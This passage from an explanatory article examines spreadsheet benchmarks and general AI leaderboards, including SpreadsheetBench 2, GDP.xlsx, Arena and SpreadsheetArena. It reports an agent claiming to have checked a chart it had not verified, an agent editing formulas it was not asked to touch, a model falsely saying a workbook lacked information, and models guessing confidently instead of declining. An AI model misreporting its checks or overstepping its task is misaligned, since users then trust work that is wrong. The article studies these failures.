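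A checked subset of 400 tasks is meant to avoid such problems. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* gives examples of the tasks. One user wants to round amounts to the nearest $5, rounding down when an amount is exactly halfway. Another needs a lookup that matches two columns at once, and a third wants to copy the rows that meet any of three conditions to a second sheet. GPT for Work sells an Excel assistant, which got 370 of the 400 tasks right using Claude Opus 4.7. It did about equally well on lookups and totals (91%), rearranging data (94%) and calculations (93%). The leader at the time had 94.25%, so the result must date from before July 11, 2026, when WPS AI reached 98.25%.

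These are high scores for jobs much like the sales grid. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, from the software company Grid, reports similar scores from repeated runs in 2026, with medians of 90.75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.0% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching to the newer model added less than two percentage points, and the test no longer has much room to distinguish good assistants. The difference between 94.25% and 98.25% is 16 tasks. GPT for Work disputes the reference answers for 19 of its own 30 failures, so a 16-task lead could depend partly on how the checkers settle such cases.

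The remaining failures would still matter to someone who uses an assistant all day. WPS AI failed seven of the 400 tasks, or 1.75%. If a workbook needed 25 such tasks and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9825²⁵, or about 36%. The failures can be ordinary mistakes, such as a formula with a missing dollar sign, which GPT for Work accepts as a real error.

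Much of the gap between WPS AI's scores of 73.46% and 98.25% very likely comes from the questions that the checked set leaves out. WPS AI solved about 670 of the 912 tasks in June. If it could already solve 393 of the checked 400 then, it solved only about 277 of the other 512, or 54%. The real figures may be different, because the product may have improved before July and the checkers may have corrected some tasks. A user who compares two products should first make sure that both scores come from the same set.

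### Whole business workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench 2*, published in June 2026, has 321 longer tasks. Their instructions average 429 words, compared with 86 in the first SpreadsheetBench. Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours preparing the tasks, mostly from company filings and other public financial data. They built complete workbooks, then removed parts, planted errors or specified a chart. Two other professionals tried to solve each task from the instructions alone, and the team dropped about 80 of roughly 400 candidates. Ma and colleagues' website, which covers both tests, classes 97 tasks as synthetic. These are probably the template tasks, since there are also 97 of those.

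Each model worked as an agent with a command line, a tool for viewing workbooks and up to 50 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 112 of the 321 tasks (34.89%). GPT-5.2 completed 26.79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.68%. The website dates all three results to March 26, 2026. The table shows Claude's scores for each kind of task. Sheets and cells to change are averages per task.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Sheets | Cells to change | Share of those cells right | Share of tasks right |
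|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 97 | 1.2 | 65.7 | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 15.3 | 1,164.5 | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Debugging | 100 | 21.1 | 656.6 | 50.38% | 12.00% |
| Charts | 24 | 1.7 | 88.3 | not measured | 62.50% |
| All | 321 | 11.8 | 593.5 | 77.20% | 34.89% |

The templates are most like the sales grid. They have one or two sheets and about 66 cells to fill. Claude Opus 4.6 got about half of the templates completely right, much lower than products scored on the checked forum questions a few months later.

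Charts look easiest, but they are scored more leniently. Graders check each chart against a list of conditions, such as having the right title and values. The paper describes 62.50% as the average share of conditions met, but on the website a chart counts as correct if it meets more than 70% of them. The website's rule fits the numbers better, because every model's chart score corresponds to a whole number of the 24 tasks (62.50% is exactly 15). Under that rule, a chart can pass with several faults, whereas a workbook of a thousand cells fails if one cell is wrong.

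Nobody has published a human score for these tasks. The reviewers' work shows that people can solve them, but not how often a professional would get every cell right on the first attempt. Without that figure, we can't tell from a score of 34.89% whether an assistant is better or worse than the person who would otherwise do the job.

### Cells and tasks

The last two columns of the table give a cell-level score and a task-level score. The cell-level score is the share of required cell changes that the assistant got right, averaged over tasks. The task-level score is the share of tasks in which the assistant got every required change right. For this score, *SpreadsheetBench 2* also checks the cells that needed no change, so an assistant that damages another part of the workbook fails the task.

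The sales grid shows how much the two can differ. Suppose every region sold something in every month and the test requires the 48 totals.

| What the assistant delivers | Cell-level score | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| The correct formula in all 48 cells | 100% | right |
| The same, with a wrong number typed over one total | 97.9% | wrong |
| The formula without dollar signs on its column letters | 8.3% | wrong |
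| 48 correct totals, but one sales target changed by accident | 100% | wrong |
| 48 correct totals typed in as numbers | 100% | right, if the test compares only values |

The second and third results both fail, although one has a single bad cell and the other 44. A user could repair either by copying the right formula into the grid, but the single bad cell would be much harder to find. The fourth result has a perfect cell score but still does harm. Neither score alone measures how much work users will have to do afterwards.

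For Claude Opus 4.6 in financial modelling, the two scores were 89.69% by cell and 34.00% by task. Together they show what the failed tasks looked like. There were 100 tasks, and the 34 that passed had all their target cells right. The other 66 therefore had, on average,

(89.69 − 34.00) / 66 ≈ 0.84,

or about 84% of their target cells right. The same calculation gives 81% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the failed tasks may even have had every target cell right and failed because the agent changed something else. In debugging, Claude's failed tasks had only about 44% of their target cells right, so those workbooks were a long way from finished.

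Wrong cells also come in groups. If each cell had an 89.69% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 1,164 cells in an average task right would be 0.8969¹¹⁶⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁵. An agent with independent errors would need to get about 99.9% of cells right to complete 34% of tasks that size. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 34% with a much lower share of cells right, so its errors must have been concentrated in some tasks, and probably in some parts of those tasks.

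A rough calculation suggests how large the groups are. If a task consists of ten blocks of cells, and each block has a 0.8969 probability of being entirely right, the probability that the whole task is right is 0.8969¹⁰, or 34%. Ten is only a rough number because tasks vary greatly in size and difficulty, but it is close to what the tasks require. One task about Procter & Gamble has eight parts, and another about a bank has six groups of empty cells. Each part usually needs one formula, which the agent copies along a row, so a mistake in the formula makes the whole row wrong.

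Errors also spread through formulas that depend on one another. In one sample task, the agent has to fill in missing rows for tax, transport costs and depreciation. Filling them in correctly lowers 2026 profit after tax from $28.1 million to $18.4 million and cash at the end of that year from $19.9 million to $10.8 million, and it changes the cash figures for every later year. A mistake in the tax row would therefore affect the profit, the cash flow and each year's closing balance. The cell-level score would count all of these as errors, while Panko and Halverson's method, described earlier, would count one error.

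This makes the comparison with people less discouraging than the raw task-level score does, but a gap remains. At Panko's average error rate of 3.9% per formula, a person would get ten distinct formulas all right about two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 managed about one third in March 2026. This comparison is loose because Panko's participants worked on simpler problems, and finance professionals might well do worse on the harder ones here. But it is fairer than comparing 3.9% with the share of a thousand cells that came out wrong.

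The choice of score can change the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly more target cells right than GPT-5.2 (70.91% against 69.85%) but completed fewer tasks (23.68% against 26.79%). The gap in completed tasks is ten out of 321, and the researchers ran each model too few times to publish error margins, so the order of the two is uncertain on either measure. Claude Opus 4.6 led by a wider margin on both measures.

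### Repairing planted errors

Debugging had the lowest scores. The agent receives a workbook with planted errors but isn't told where they are or what kind they are. One sample task is to check and fix the file thoroughly, with wrong formulas, broken references, inconsistent formatting and departures from best practice listed among the possible problems. The table lists the ten types of error, with the share of target cells that the two best models repaired in March 2026.

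| Type of error | What is wrong | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | a cost appears as income, or the reverse | 86.6% | 20.3% |
| Faulty lookup | INDEX and MATCH use the wrong range or setting | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| Relative or absolute reference | a dollar sign is missing or misplaced | 56.5% | 32.4% |
| Inconsistent colour | colours don't follow the workbook's own system | 48.5% | 61.9% |
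| Mixed units | thousands and millions in one calculation | 45.0% | 31.9% |
| Reference to another sheet | the link is missing or points to the wrong cell | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| Double counting | a total includes the same amount twice | 40.3% | 56.6% |
| Typed-in number | a formula contains a value that belongs in a cell | 39.5% | 31.3% |
| Wrong average | the average covers the wrong range | 27.3% | 37.7% |
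| Visible error | cells show #REF!, #NUM! or similar | 18.4% | 22.3% |

With 100 tasks spread over ten types, each of these figures rests on fairly few workbooks, so small differences mean little. Claude's lead on wrong signs is too large to dismiss, but GPT-5.2 did better on double counting. Someone who wants a second check of a workbook may therefore gain more from using a different model than from asking the same one again.

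Agents score lowest on errors that anyone can see. These errors keep the user from relying on a wrong number, but they can be harder to repair than hidden ones. In a sample task about an investment, nearly every cell in a table of expected returns shows #REF!. A single broken reference on another sheet can cause this, even if the table's own formulas are correct. The agent has to trace the chain of formulas back to the first break and work out which cell the lost reference used to point to, because Excel no longer stores that information in the formula.

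Part of the low debugging score may come from the request. Telling an assistant to fix anything that departs from best practice can lead it to make changes that aren't in the reference answer, and any such change to a cell's value would fail the task. The tasks aren't arbitrary, since the researchers accepted each one only after the reviewers reached matching solutions. But a user who asks an assistant to "fix everything" in a real workbook has no reference answer to help them spot unwanted changes.

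### Too little inspection and the wrong cells

*SpreadsheetBench 2* sorts Claude Opus 4.6's failures into six groups: misunderstanding the task, inspecting the workbook too little, changing the wrong cells, running out of turns, producing a faulty format or file, and other causes. Inspecting too little and changing the wrong cells were the most common. The researchers defined the groups by hand from a sample, then used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to sort the failures. This means an Anthropic tool classified an Anthropic model's failures, but the cases the paper describes in detail support its main finding.

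The clearest example is the bank workbook. Claude had to fill six groups of empty cells, including the book value per share, which is a company's equity divided by its number of shares. It wrote the formula from general knowledge as row 26 divided by row 32. The definition was correct, but the references didn't match the workbook's layout. The other formulas had the same fault, and only three of 73 target cells came out right. Claude also filled some cells that had to stay empty for existing formulas to work, which caused new errors elsewhere. One cell showed #VALUE! instead of 0.0236.

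A reader who saw only the formula's description would have approved it. In the sales workbook, the same error would be a well-formed SUMIFS that mistakes column B for the amounts and column C for the regions. Describing the columns in the request prevents that mistake in a small sheet. In a workbook with 15 sheets, the user can't realistically describe everything, so the agent has to look at how neighbouring rows do the same calculation.

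Looking at a neighbouring row isn't always enough either. In a task about Procter & Gamble, Claude had to calculate the ratio of debt to equity. The next row calculated a different ratio, using the sum of short-term and long-term borrowing. Claude copied that sum into its formula, but the reference answer used only long-term borrowing. In one cell the result was 0.4591 instead of 0.2265, about twice as high but still believable. Claude got 88% of the task's target cells right.

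In another task, a workbook about the car-repair company Monro contained three double-counting errors. Claude found all three during its inspection but fixed only two. The third was clear enough, because two lines of the balance sheet took their amounts from the same cells, but Claude set it aside with some patterns that were less clearly wrong. It got about 90% of the target cells right but failed the task. A user would have done better to also ask for a list of suspected errors, including any left unfixed.

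Agents can also make changes nobody asked for. One task asked for corrections to font colours in a valuation of the software company Atlassian, where blue marks typed-in values, black marks formulas and green marks links to other sheets. Claude worked out the colour system, but most of its changes were to formulas it hadn't been asked to correct. It got none of the target cells right, and in one that only needed blue text, it changed the correct value of −0.3 to 0.3.

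An agent's claim to have checked its work is weak evidence that it did. In a chart task, Claude ran three checks, none of which confirmed that the chart was complete, but it still wrote that the file contained all four data series as required. The finished chart met 3 of 23 conditions. Its columns overlapped, and the title and some of the values were wrong.

### Scores since March 2026

WPS AI has since beaten the 34.89% on *SpreadsheetBench 2* with a score of 50.86%, which 张 reported on September 13, 2026. The report compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same scores those models had in March. By the end of September, however, researchers were testing Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on other spreadsheet work. The September result therefore shows that the best score rose by about 16 percentage points in half a year, but it doesn't show that WPS AI was ahead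 of the strongest models then available.

Length alone doesn't explain why WPS AI did so much worse on the business workbooks than on the forum questions. If a long task were a chain of forum questions, each with a 98.25% chance of success, it would take 38 in a row to bring the chance of finishing without an error down to 51%. The sample modelling tasks have six to eight parts, and eight steps at 98.25% would still succeed 87% of the time. The individual steps must be harder too, probably because the agent first has to find out where everything is.

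Newer models have done well on a related test, Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which asks them to build financial models in Excel. On October 20, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 75.94%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 75.71% and Gemini 4 Argon with 75.24%. The top ten models were within five points of one another. The tasks are different, so comparing 76.67% with 34.89% doesn't measure progress. But the results suggest that the March scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do with a financial workbook late in the year. Claude Fable 5.1 took almost half an hour and cost $15.93 per test on average.

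### Questions about an existing workbook

Sometimes a user wants only an answer from a file, not a formula, and *GDP.xlsx* tests this. Garre and colleagues grade only the text of the reply, so a model can do well without writing any formulas into the workbook. The 70 requests come from 13 fields of work, and 58 of them never use the word "tab" or "sheet". The files hold 2.18 million filled cells in total, though half have fewer than about 3,600.

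Requiring a reply to meet every criterion is demanding because each task has about 11 of them, for a total of 791. In more than half of the tasks, the reply must list every correct item and nothing else. Garre and colleagues gave 20 model set-ups up to five scored attempts at each task. As of September 30, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%. The median was 19.3%.

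For the property workbook, the assistant had to make a table of tenancies with a discount about to end or a lease that someone could still end early. Nine qualified, and Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of them with no false entries. Scored by item, that is two thirds of the answer, but the attempt failed. That seems fair, because a manager who wants to know which rents may change would miss three tenancies.

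In two other failed attempts, the models missed evidence that a person would have found more easily. Gemini 3.8 Flash had to name an electrical cabinet and chose the wrong one from a list of equipment. The right label appeared only in a diagram pasted as a picture onto another sheet. GPT 6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main sheet and stated that the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab identified who was handling it and showed that only one of the products was cleared. The false statement is arguably worse than the wrong recommendation, since it would discourage the user from looking for the information.

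Partial credit would raise the scores but not necessarily make them more informative. Many criteria only forbid a particular mistake or apply only if the reply mentions a certain item, so an empty reply meets 263 of the 791 criteria, about a third, although it passes no task. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would pass a task with 11 criteria about 40% of the time, close to Gemini 4 Argon's 38.3%. Criteria within a task are surely related, so Gemini 4 Argon's real rate per criterion could be lower, but its replies could still be mostly right.

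The tasks grew out of work that AI models had already got wrong, so a user with a simple request, such as the total sales of one region, should expect a much better result. Choosing tasks this way makes the test useful for comparing strong models, because most of the tasks are still too hard for most of them. Scores are changing rapidly, with Gemini 4 Argon scoring 28 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

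The ranking of the top models is less certain than the gap between those two generations. Garre and colleagues estimate that the choice of tasks gives Gemini 4 Argon's score a standard error of up to 5.8 points, so its eight-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could shrink considerably on a different set of 70 requests. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Argon on Vals AI's test of building financial models. That test involves building a new workbook, while the earlier one involves finding every relevant entry in someone else's. Neither result settles which model is more likely to put the dollar signs in a formula in the right places.

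## What do general leaderboards rank, and why can the top model be worse at formulas?

Some general leaderboards rank models by users' votes on pairs of answers, and others by an average score across several benchmarks. In both cases, most of the results behind a model's rank come from tasks unrelated to spreadsheets.

### Ratings from votes

Arena, until recently called LMArena, is the best-known vote-based ranking and began as a PhD project at UC Berkeley. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), came with about 100,000 votes. By November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

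A plain count of wins would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and calculates the chance that model i beats model j as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would change nothing.

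On the November board, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,507. A 20-point gap gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−20/400)) = 0.529, so Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 53% of votes between the two, excluding ties. It should win about 55% against the fifteenth-place model, which was 34 points behind. A user who switched from the fifteenth model to the first might not notice any difference.

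According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), Bradley–Terry ratings assume that the votes are an unbiased sample and that a chain of comparisons connects all the models. The method also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. A single rating per model can't show that A writes better essays than B but worse formulas.

### Ratings from an average of tests

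Artificial Analysis runs benchmarks itself and combines the scores into an Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, with each category worth 25%.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | produce files for long business projects | 15% |
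| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | carry out tasks across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | answer questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complete tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | complete scientific tasks on a command line | 15% |
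| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | solve research-style physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | answer factual questions or admit not knowing | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | answer very hard questions from many fields | 10% |

None of the nine tests in this list is mainly about writing formulas, although spreadsheets are among the source files in AA-Briefcase and Google Sheets is one of the simulated apps in AutomationBench. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page mentions a test of quantitative analysis on spreadsheets and documents. This is probably AA-AnalystAgent, whose results the company reports but leaves out of the index.

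Even this index depends partly on a kind of vote. For AA-Briefcase, AI judges compare pairs of submissions on depth of analysis and quality of presentation, and those comparisons count alongside a checklist of requirements.

The tests also change often. Artificial Analysis shifted its index toward agent tasks in June 2026 and announced another version in September, so a model's scores from different months may not measure the same things.

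### How averaging hides a weakness

Suppose that 2% of the requests on a voting site concern spreadsheets (an invented figure). A model wins 60% of votes against a rival on all other requests but only 30% on spreadsheets. Overall, it wins

0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 30% = 59.4%.

On the rating scale, a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 points and 59.4% to a lead of 66. The weakness reduces the model's lead by four points, less than the seven-point gap between the top two models on Arena's November board. In a ranking based only on spreadsheet requests, the model would be 147 points behind its rival.

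A composite index has the same problem. If Artificial Analysis added a formula test with the 5% weight that GDP.pdf has, a model that scored 60 on it instead of 90 would lose 1.5 points in the index. Averaging across categories can also hide large differences. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model scores, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, whose index score of 26.0 is the average of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same index score, but would probably be much worse at knowledge work and better at coding.

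Narrower boards help somewhat. Arena has a separate ranking for software and IT, based on about a third of its text votes. Claude Opus 5.5 drops from fifth on the full text board to ninth on this one, and Claude Fable 5.2, eighth on the full board, isn't in the top 15. But the same four models are in the top four on both boards, and software requests cover far more than formulas. Arena's menu lists boards for web development, search, documents and several kinds of image and video, but none for spreadsheets.

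### What a voter can see

A larger share of spreadsheet requests would help only if voters could tell a right formula from a wrong one. If a user asks for the formula in G2 of the sales grid, one model might reply with the correct SUMIFS and one line of explanation, while another leaves out the dollar signs before the column letters but explains every argument under neat headings. Both formulas give the right total in G2, so even a user who pastes them into a workbook may see no difference until they copy them to the right. A user who only reads the replies will reasonably prefer the better explanation.

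Researchers who need reliable votes try to ensure that voters have used the result before judging it. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites from Arena and kept only those in which the voter had spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences about code after it had been run. With either approach, voters might still not notice a missing dollar sign in a spreadsheet formula.

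Surge AI, a much harsher critic, claims that voters skim for two seconds and choose answers that are long, heavily formatted or full of emojis. It reports that its staff re-read 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one vote, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.

Surge AI sells evaluations, so it has a commercial reason to call a free rival worthless. In its article, it gives no evidence for the two-second figure and doesn't explain how it chose the votes or whether the readers knew which answer had won. The 52% disagreement rate is also suspiciously high, since someone choosing between two answers by coin toss would disagree with about half the votes. Taken literally, it means that votes contain no information about quality, which is hard to believe when Arena's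 leaderboard places nearly every model from 2023 near the bottom. The cake pan is a fair example of what can go wrong, but the 52% isn't a usable error rate.

Arena also has commercial interests. It began selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies in September 2025, and later announced that it had reached $100 million in annualized revenue within eight months.

Arena has also tried to correct for some of these problems. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes how the rating formula now adjusts for a bias toward the answer on the left in one type of vote. In June 2026, Arena added a ranking of agents that uses signs such as whether people download the file, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. These may be better evidence than a vote about style, but a user who hasn't noticed a silent error will download the workbook too. On September 30, Arena also changed the score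 for how well a model responds to correction. The score had counted only what happened after a user objected, so a model that got things right at once earned no credit.

### Picking the best of many private versions

Developers can also affect the ratings. Singh and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, studied about 2 million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main board in March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

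Publishing only the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some score higher by luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's small model Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points, though the paper's summary gives roughly 100 points for ten versions.

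The advantage from training on votes may last longer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks, which suggests that a company can climb an Arena-style ranking without making its model better at much else.

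Arena argued in reply that the size of the simulated boost depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. Arena also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that an AI judge does the scoring on ArenaHard. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

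Arena is right about the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high on average. That is close to Arena's figure of 11, and fresh votes would remove the excess. But versions of a model are seldom identical. If one of the 27 wins votes because its answers are longer and friendlier, new voters will like it too, and it will keep its advantage. Arena counts such a gain as a real improvement in the model. It may be one for conversation, but it doesn't help with the sales grid. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response didn't address what he considered the most interesting point, the freedom to publish only the best score.

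The final version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the provider with 27 private versions then published one model, which took second place. According to Surge AI, Meta had tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick specifically for the leaderboard, and when someone asked it the time, it replied with bullet points and emojis. The Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard ranks 260th, behind the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is almost a year older. Anyone who chose the model because it ranked second very likely got a much weaker one.

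Singh and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, which they disclose in the paper. Cohere's models compete on Arena, and the team began its study after noticing that one of these models appeared in few contests. In their slides, Singh and colleagues still describe large-scale evaluation by users as a valuable signal when organisers do it properly.

### A vote on whole workbooks

*SpreadsheetArena* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) applied Arena's method to spreadsheets, which makes it possible to see what voters reward in them. Experts wrote 436 starting requests in six categories, including finance, research, supply chains and small businesses, and users added their own. For each request, a voter saw eight anonymous workbooks in four pairs. The voter could switch between values and formulas, then chose the better workbook in each pair or judged both good or both bad. By January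 28, 2026, the site had 4,357 votes on 16 models. Voters preferred one workbook in 87.5% of the votes and judged both bad in 8.5%.

Each model had to write the whole workbook in one go, as structured text that the voter's browser turned into a spreadsheet. Unlike an agent, it couldn't open the result and correct it. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 1,550 points on a scale that sets GPT-4o at 1,000.

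Kundurthy and colleagues then measured 29 features of every workbook and added them to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each feature's coefficient shows how strongly it was associated with winning when the models and other features were held equal. Sixteen of the 29 had a statistically clear association. The table lists the strongest of these, along with three formula features that had no clear association.

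| Feature of the workbook | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Larger share of cells with text | +1.56 |
| Higher rate of formula errors | −1.34 |
| More cells with a coloured background | +1.15 |
| Larger share of numbers | +1.02 |
| Tall, narrow layout | −0.81 |
| Wide layout (more columns) | +0.73 |
| Lookup functions | no clear effect |
| Conditional functions | no clear effect |
| Numbers typed into formulas | no clear effect |

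Voters clearly disliked visible errors. But if the features are shares of cells or formulas, as their names suggest, raising the share of coloured cells by about 12 percentage points could offset a 10-point rise in the share of formulas with errors. Typed-in numbers such as the 0.05 in `=G2*0.05` made no measurable difference to the vote. The features don't include silent errors, because open-ended requests have no reference answers, so the study can't directly measure how often voters missed them.

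After adjusting for these features, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed first but fell to 1,333 points, and Gemini 3 Pro moved from fourth to second with 1,268. The predicted chance that Claude Opus 4.5 would beat Gemini 3 Pro fell from 79% to 59%. Some of those lost 20 percentage points may have reflected real quality, because good labels help a reader and a model that labels its tables well may also calculate well. Kundurthy and colleagues warn that the adjusted scores don't predict what would happen if a model changed its formatting.

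They also report that preferences differ by field. In finance, workbooks that followed the profession's colour conventions won more often. In academic work, number formatting seemed to hurt, and Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from first to ninth of 11 models after adjustment. The academic results are weak evidence because only two of the 29 features passed the usual 5% threshold in that category, and chance alone would produce one or two.

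An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, also labelled why each losing workbook lost. Presentation was a reason in 57% to 96% of losses, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5's losses stood out because the judge found that 74% involved a workbook that looked plausible but wasn't trustworthy, for example because the inputs weren't connected to the results, and 52% involved wrong calculations, compared with 35% and 20% for GPT-5. (The paper's text swaps the 74% and 52%, but its table and definitions fit the order given here.)

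Kundurthy and colleagues conclude that Claude models' losses come disproportionately from faults that non-experts find hard to detect. But Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 16.5% of its contests, while GPT-5 lost 58.2%. Losing workbooks with the plausible but untrustworthy kind of fault made up about 12% of all Claude Opus 4.5's contests and 20% of GPT-5's. The judge labelled only losing workbooks, so nobody knows how many of Claude's winning workbooks had the same faults. The labels are also rough. In a check of 50 workbooks, the judge's labels included the fault an expert considered most important in 78% of cases. But the judge gave each workbook an average of 3.5 of the seven possible labels, so random labels would have included that fault about half the time.

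The most direct evidence on whether votes track quality comes from expert ratings. Five people with at least two years of experience in financial modelling rated 104 workbooks from 52 finance contests, without knowing which model had made each workbook or which had won. The average rating was 2.87 out of 5. Formula conventions scored 3.34 and freedom from errors 3.28, while colour coding and formatting scored 1.95. On this evidence, the attractive workbooks voters liked were not formatted the way finance professionals want.

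Experts and voters preferred the same workbook in 22 contests and different ones in 17, and the experts rated the two equally in the other 13. Excluding those ties, they agreed 56.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With only 39 contests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 72%. The experts also often disagreed with each other. On the 15 workbooks that three of them rated, agreement was between 0.27 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the disagreement with voters must therefore come from the experts' own inconsistency. The study gives good reason to doubt that votes identify the most correct financial workbook, but it doesn't show that votes are no better than chance.

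The version of *SpreadsheetArena* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, comes with the requests, workbooks and votes, so someone could check the formulas in the winning workbooks and see how often voters chose workbooks with wrong formulas.

### A high rank and frequent guessing

A model can also rank near the top while often answering questions it should decline. AA-Omniscience measures this with 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

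In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall and reported a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). A month earlier, it had reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Suppose that two models each know the answers to 60% of the 3,000 questions. Of the 1,200 questions each doesn't know, a model with a 59% rate would answer 708 wrongly, compared with 48 for a model with a 4% rate.

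This difference hardly affects the index, because the hallucination rate makes up only 5% of it. A gap of 55 percentage points changes the total by 2.75 points, which good results elsewhere can easily outweigh. A model can also know the most without guessing the least. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first for the share of correct answers, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon first for the lowest hallucination rate.

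Many tests encourage guessing. If a wrong answer scores the same as a blank one, a model gains by always answering, as Artificial Analysis noted when it introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Models can improve quickly on this measure when developers work on it. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

Guessing matters most to a spreadsheet user on questions of fact, such as whether Excel 2019 has XLOOKUP or which options a function accepts. A confident wrong answer may lead the user to look for the fault in the data. But a formula that might be wrong can still be useful if the user tests it. AA-Omniscience contains no formula-writing tasks, so 59% is not the rate at which GPT-6.2 Astra gets formulas wrong.

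### What a general rank can predict

Leaderboards can still help in choosing an assistant. Artificial Analysis states that a model's intelligence "generally translates across use cases," and some evidence from spreadsheets supports this. Fifteen of the 16 models in *SpreadsheetArena* are also on Arena's text board, and their two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The two sites may have used different settings for some models. Both also rely on votes, so voters' shared preference for well-presented answers could explain part of the correlation.

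Tests with reference answers also suggest that Arena's top ten includes good candidates for spreadsheet work, though the best may not rank first. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score in the *SpreadsheetBench 2* paper of June 2026, was still seventh on Arena's text board in November. Three of the four models that led Vals AI's test of building financial models in October were in Arena's top ten, but the test's leader, Claude Fable 5.1, was only ninth.

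General ranks are much less helpful for choosing among the best models. For the six strongest models in *SpreadsheetArena*, the rank correlation with the text board falls to 0.6, and that figure is uncertain with so few models. In early 2026, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro led Arena's text board with 1,489 points to Claude Opus 4.5's 1,468, so Gemini should win 53% of votes between them. Based on ratings from votes on workbooks at about the same time, Claude had a 79% chance of beating Gemini.

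## How much of a score belongs to the model, and how much to the software and the test?

Leaderboards list scores under the names of models, but a model needs other software to open a workbook, show it the cells, carry out its edits and save the file. Researchers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for everything around the model that a user receives as one product, including the default settings and the workflow. The test affects the score too, because its authors decide which answers are right and may have published those answers where models could learn them.

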